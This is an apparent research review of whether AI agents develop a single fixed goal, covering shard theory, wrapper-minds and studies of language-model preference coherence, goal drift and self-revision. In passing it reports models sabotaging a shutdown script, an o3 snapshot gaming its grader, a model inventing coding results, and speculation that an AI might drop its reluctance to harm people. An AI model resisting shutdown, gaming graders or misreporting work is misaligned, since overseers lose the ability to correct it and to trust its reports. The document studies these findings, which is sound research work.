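The blogger nostalgebraist uses the name "wrapper-mind" for an agent whose intelligence serves a single fixed goal. The rest of the agent can learn and change, but its thinking can't revise the goal. Nostalgebraist contrasts this with a boy who loves spaceships when he is eight. At eighteen he might love astronautical engineering, and at thirty an abstract branch of physics. If he were a wrapper-mind, he would use all his adult abilities to pursue the idea of a spaceship he had at eight.

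People's values change as their understanding of the world changes. A parent who claims to love their child unconditionally might find that their love was conditional if a machine turned the child's mind into Napoleon's. Nostalgebraist thinks wrapper-minds are far more dangerous than other intelligent agents, because they would push the world to extremes that almost nobody else wanted and couldn't be talked out of it. An advanced AI without a fixed goal could still displace humanity as the dominant species, but people might be able to reason with it.

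Nostalgebraist doesn't think minds with fixed goals are inevitable, since people don't have fixed goals and current AI models don't generally seem to either. An agent that already has a fixed goal will want to protect it, but that doesn't explain how it got one. One reader answered that an agent with unstable goals may have reason to stabilize them, since agents with stable goals are better at getting what they want. This argument, like Turner's about bargaining, explains only why an agent would stop undermining itself. An agent can do that and still leave its values open to new evidence and arguments.

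Thane Ruthenis, another AI safety writer, argues that shard theory correctly describes a middle stage between simple rules of thumb and a wrapper-mind. In Ruthenis's example, a person has learned to become alert when they hear crunching noises in a forest at night. By asking what the reaction is for, they can work out an explicit goal of avoiding an ambush by a predator. The goal is more useful than the reaction because the person can teach it to a child, and can also use it to choose a campsite away from noisy waterfalls and to watch for strange smells or movements in the grass.

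Ruthenis expects an intelligent agent to repeat this process. It might combine avoiding ambushes with escaping from fights it can't win, and conclude that it wants to avoid death. It might then combine that with its concern for family and tribe, and arrive at a goal such as human prosperity. Eventually it would fit everything it cares about into a unified goal, though the goal might still have several parts. Ruthenis thinks training favors this because agents with explicit goals cope better in unfamiliar situations, where their old habits no longer work.

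Once an agent has an explicit goal, it can overrule the reactions that the goal came from. Suppose a person's fear of noises in the forest leads them to form the goal of avoiding predators. If they know there are no predators in the forest, they will ignore the fear. That is sensible when the fear is only about predators. It would be much more worrying if an AI decided that its reluctance to harm people was only a crude means to some broader goal, and that the goal didn't require reluctance in this case.

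The example of the forest is convincing because the fear serves a further purpose, but it's less clear what purpose liking a friend serves. An agent that treated every value as a clue to something deeper would be assuming that there is something deeper to find, which is what Ruthenis needs to show. One critic thought that people who call themselves utilitarians often adopt the theory only superficially. In the critic's view, they still make nearly all their decisions from the same separate habits and feelings as before, and would be anxious about actually losing their other values.

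Ruthenis also argues that training on varied enough tasks should favor an agent that pursues the training objective itself, because any other goal would sometimes distract it. A reader pointed out that a smart agent with a different goal could perform just as well by acting as if it pursued that objective. We therefore can't infer from selection for good performance which goal a unified agent would have, or that an agent has only one goal, since an agent with several could act the same way.

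Another difficulty is that an AI without a fixed goal could still build a wrapper-mind, which has one. One of nostalgebraist's readers agreed that human values don't take this form, but thought that people, or AI systems like them, should eventually build wrapper-minds to manage the universe, because using its resources inefficiently would be an enormous waste. An AI with many values might reach the same conclusion and build a maximizer to serve those values. It would have good reason to hesitate, because a maximizer that got those values slightly wrong could be as dangerous to it as to us. But it might take the risk if it feared that a rival would build one first.

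### Values that support one another

Grietzer, by contrast, thinks an agent reflects to find ways its values can support one another, not to reduce them to a single value. In his example of mathematics, the different kinds of good work tend to promote one another, so a mathematician can care about all of them without finding a more basic quantity behind them.

An agent could examine honesty and kindness in the same way. People are more willing to listen to hard truths from someone who is kind to them, and an honest person is better able to find out what would help. Reflection might change how the agent practices each value, so that it stops telling comforting lies and learns to choose a better moment for bad news. It would still value both, and neither merely as a means to the other.

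This approach also offers an answer to Soares's example of mocking a rival group. The person would judge their enjoyment by whether it fits with their other values, however strong it is. If they value fairness and curiosity, and the enjoyment makes them less fair and less curious about what their opponents think, they have a reason to give it up.

Some conflicts would remain, because honesty and kindness sometimes require different things. The argument about bad trades applies here too. If the agent gave up a lot of kindness for a little honesty one day and did the reverse the next, it would do worse on both, so it has a reason to make such trade-offs more consistently. But it can do this for the choices it actually faces without working out how much honesty would justify each possible amount of cruelty.

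A more serious problem is that bad values can also support one another. In a criminal gang, loyalty, ruthlessness and ambition may each make the others more effective. An AI that looked for mutual support among its values could become more reliably honest and kind if it began with honesty and kindness, but it would also find strong mutual support if it began with curiosity, ambition and a desire to collect resources.

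## Whether more capable models have more unified preferences

Several of the arguments about reflection predict that an agent's values will become more unified as it grows more capable. Researchers have begun to test this on language models, but they don't all measure the same thing. A model can do any one of these without doing the others: give consistent answers when asked to choose between imaginary outcomes, keep working towards an assigned goal throughout a long task, or pursue one outcome of its own in every situation, as an outcome maximizer would.

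### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between the two outcomes.

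They then searched for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a random number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose three outcomes have means of 0, 1 and 2, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will pick the middle outcome over the lowest 84% of the time, the highest over the middle 84% of the time, and the highest over the lowest 98% of the time. If the model actually picked the lowest over the highest half the time, no set of means could fit all three results.

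Larger models had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their other choices more accurately. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. The value larger models put on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

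Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger, and that some of these values are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, as one would expect if their values resist change. But they were also more opposed to gaining power by force.

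These fitted functions predict choices that the researchers didn't use to fit them, so they are more informative than the function in Rohin Shah's recipe, which can describe any behavior. However, the main choices all came from one kind of situation, a short question outside any larger task. An agent made of shards could have orderly preferences in that situation and different, equally orderly preferences in another.

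### Changing the task around the choice

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 50. The models made the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task at all. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed. On average, the rankings from two contexts had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But on average, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

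The rates at which the models would trade one outcome for another changed more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another, and the rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Suppose a model values a life at $1 million in an essay and $1.89 million in a Reddit post. It would give up a life for $1.1 million in the essay and pay $1.8 million to save one in the post. After both trades, it would have $700,000 less and would have saved no more lives. An agent that maximized one fixed function of lives and money would never accept both trades.

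Random variation doesn't explain these differences. In a related test where Llama 70B ranked countries, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's output.

The most capable of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest, Llama 8B, was the least. We would expect the opposite if capability made preferences less dependent on the situation, though five models are too few to establish a trend. The results fit contextual values well, but they also fit a less interesting explanation. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it thinks the user would want the post to say, and a better writer would adapt more to each task. Trhlik and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

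Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the outcomes instead of the context. They took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and compared seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, the versions might range from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers the weak drug to a new library, it should also prefer the cure to the library, so its preference for the drug over the library should never weaken as the drug improves.

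Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the resulting curves never fell. The models could usually tell which version was better, since they picked it about 97% of the time when comparing two directly. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, but reasoning before answering improved consistency throughout the GPT-5.4 family.

| Model | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
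|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict because a single small dip anywhere in a curve counts as a failure. Each curve has six steps, so if dips were independent, a dip in about one of every twelve steps would produce the average score of 59.5%. However, a completely flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 80.1%, but its average curve was notably flat, so its score may partly reflect indifference to how good each version was. Most of the models' preferences rose overall as the outcomes improved. A utility function can therefore summarize a model's preferences fairly well and still get many of the finer comparisons wrong.

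Other studies have found more basic inconsistencies. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that some of 30 models switched their choice between a short-term and a long-term option when researchers reversed the order of the options. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various items, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, this result is weaker evidence about their own.

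### When models have to act on their choices

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models do the tasks they chose, because hypothetical choices have no consequences for a model. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting temperatures or writing metaphors. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. More capable models also had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, which supports the main finding of *Utility Engineering* in a more realistic setting. Several models strongly favored whichever option was in a particular position, but the researchers corrected for this.

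Models liked explaining concepts and answering well-written questions, and disliked obscene questions and work from the real estate industry. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. Someone who tells the truth when asked but avoids such conversations has only part of the virtue of honesty. For now, these preferences look more like separate likes and dislikes that happen to be orderly, though some deeper aim could explain them all.

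Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, came closer to testing whether a model pursues an outcome. They fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and the functions predicted 94.4% of the choices they had set aside for checking. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as an essay or a translation, and told them that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality, and others low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared the work.

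| What differed between the two versions | How often judges preferred the version listed first |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea to work hard or no plea | 76.8% |
| The role of a "world-class" writer or a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

Promising the models an outcome they preferred didn't reliably improve their work, although they could evidently do better when asked. An outcome maximizer that believed the offer would have tried harder for outcomes it valued more. The models may not have believed it, but they didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund, because their work got worse when the cause was harmful. Perhaps developers have trained them to work equally well for every harmless purpose, as people expect of a professional. In any case, the models ranked outcomes consistently in a questionnaire but didn't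 reliably work harder for the ones they ranked higher.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that people, the most intelligent creatures we know, are a "hot mess" of changing and conflicting aims, whereas fears about misaligned AI often assume that a superintelligent system will pursue its goal with perfect consistency. In a small survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how coherent they seemed. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

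Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models by dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has high bias, and a model that keeps switching between answers has high variance. The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times and calculated error-incoherence, the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the errors are entirely consistent, to 1, when they are entirely random.

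They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and safety questionnaires. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of the rise, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a larger share of random error, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases. Averaging several attempts reduced it more, but an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

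The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it steadily. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

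*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that is random, doesn't measure how large the error is. A superhuman system that almost never failed could have very high error-incoherence because its few mistakes were random, yet be excellent at pursuing a goal that people didn't want. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent. Someone replying for the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that the team had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent across repeated attempts. The later version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

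The measure also tends to rise when a model simply becomes more accurate. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that on multiple-choice questions it is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. Here is how that works for two imaginary models that answer the same ten questions many times:

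| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 5 | 1 |
| Error rate on its other questions | 10% | 4% |
| Share of all answers that differ from its usual answer | 5% | 3.6% |
| Share of all answers that are wrong | 55% | 13.6% |
| Error-incoherence | 9% | 26% |

The stronger model changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is almost three times as high because it makes fewer consistent mistakes. When Graham and colleagues applied four measures of inconsistency that are more commonly used to the team's own data, inconsistency fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three model families they checked. So the study gives little reason to think larger models will be less consistent.

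The finding about long reasoning holds up better against this criticism, but it doesn't show that reasoning causes random errors. A model that is already unsure may both reason for longer and change its answer more often. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* likewise argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. A deeper problem is that most of the errors come from exams and coding tasks, where even a perfectly consistent error need not be a sign of a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question, for example, probably has a false belief.

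Graham and colleagues also ran their own test on newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They argue that a model may give conflicting answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the answers. In one well-known experiment, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. Most of this resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing.

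To avoid such cases, the team wrote 175 clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously good answer. One was whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet and mail the wallet back. They asked each question 20 times, and another AI model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. (An even split between two positions would count as 2.) A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4, and when asked who it was, it described five incompatible identities. The models in experiments on emergent misalignment may therefore have less consistent malicious aims than their worst answers suggest.

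The low figure for ordinary models shows that they rarely contradict themselves on questions like these. The researchers don't claim this proves the models coherent, and they acknowledge that many of their questions resemble ones developers train models to answer in a particular way. A model that always refuses to copy itself to another server is consistent, but its refusal could come from a broad value or from a reply it learned for that question.

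### Keeping to a goal during long tasks

Answering one question twenty times is also different from pursuing a goal through many steps. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models ran an imaginary investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while news reports and messages urged them to favor companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its instructions, but the newer models, all from 2025, kept to the goal for 30 steps with only minor lapses.

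The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps before a newer model took over. Several models that had resisted the pressure now continued the older model's drift. Some recognized the right goal but couldn't follow it consistently. Only GPT-5.1 stayed reliable across the tests. When the researchers instead reversed a model's own instructions halfway through, the versions of Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

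These results suggest that an agent's record of its past actions is part of the situation that shapes its behavior, as shard theory would predict. But the models were following assigned goals, so the experiment measures how well they keep to instructions, not whether they have goals of their own. Greater steadiness also isn't always safer. Menon and colleagues note that an agent with a bad goal may be harder to correct if it never drifts.

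More recent work still treats drift as a problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate agent to watch for drift and bring the other agents back to their task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that do long tasks, finds that reliable completion lags behind what models can do in a single step, but reports that the length of the tasks models can finish has grown roughly exponentially. One participant in the debate about the Hot Mess study found it strange to expect capable AI to become less coherent when companies are training it to work coherently for longer.

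Training of this kind will probably make models steadier within a task, but it won't necessarily give them one goal across all their tasks. Another participant pointed out that people get better at individual projects without having one project that all the others serve. The late snapshot of o3, which became more responsive to its grader across many coding tests, is closer to having a single aim than any model in the studies of hypothetical choices, but researchers found this only in a limited range of tasks.

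### Asking models to revise their values

The theoretical disputes are mostly about what happens when an agent can reflect on and change its own values. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite the prompts that guided them, and compared the values in each model's first and last revisions across 54 runs. All the models shared three values, which were already present in the first revision. Later revisions added more contextual themes, such as adaptability, safety and care. Some differences between models remained. Claude models and GPT-5.1, for example, often wrote about acknowledging uncertainty, while GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini rarely did. Gemini didn't settle on one set of values because it kept changing its persona.

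None of this looks like many values merging into one. But it is weak evidence about more capable agents, because the models edited written instructions rather than their own weights, and a list of admirable values in a prompt may not affect what a model does. The models also had little reason to resolve conflicts between their values. The assistant that is honest in conversation but invents results in coding environments could write "be honest" in its prompt every time without noticing the inconsistency.

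Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, thinks such results may be weak evidence about later systems. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, Herd accepts that current language models aren't maximizers but calls shard theory "dangerously incomplete". In Herd's view, the theory leaves open that a future agent could become a maximizer of whichever goal or goals won a complex competition among its values, or could come to treat reward itself as its target. Herd strongly expects changes of this kind at some point, and suggests that delaying them could be one way to keep AI safe.

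The tests of o3 give some support to Herd's worry about reward, and suggest that the change can begin earlier and more gradually than a sudden shift would. Evidence that models are turning into maximizers is much weaker. More capable models have more orderly preferences in some tests, and reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models more consistent, but consistency is only one part of what Herd predicts. Herd's argument also relies on people as an example of what reflection does, but most people who reflect on their values still have many of them.

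A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to its motives, which makes it harder to tell whether more capable models have more unified preferences. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values a model states with the advice it gives, both immediately and after four steps of written reasoning, and describes how such reasoning can fail to bring a model's actions into line with its values. Trhlik and colleagues found that models writing news articles committed to a choice about halfway through their reasoning, so much of what followed may have been justification. After training on insecure code, the model that Graham and colleagues tested sometimes said that it wanted power and sometimes gave noble reasons for breaking rules. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 suggested that a model can also have thoughts about its grader that it never writes down.

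A better test of Herd's prediction would be to give a model conflicting values, let it reflect on them at length, and then compare its choices before and after in situations that didn't come up during the reflection. If it had become an outcome maximizer, it should trade the same goods at the same rate in all those situations and work harder whenever more of what it valued was at stake.
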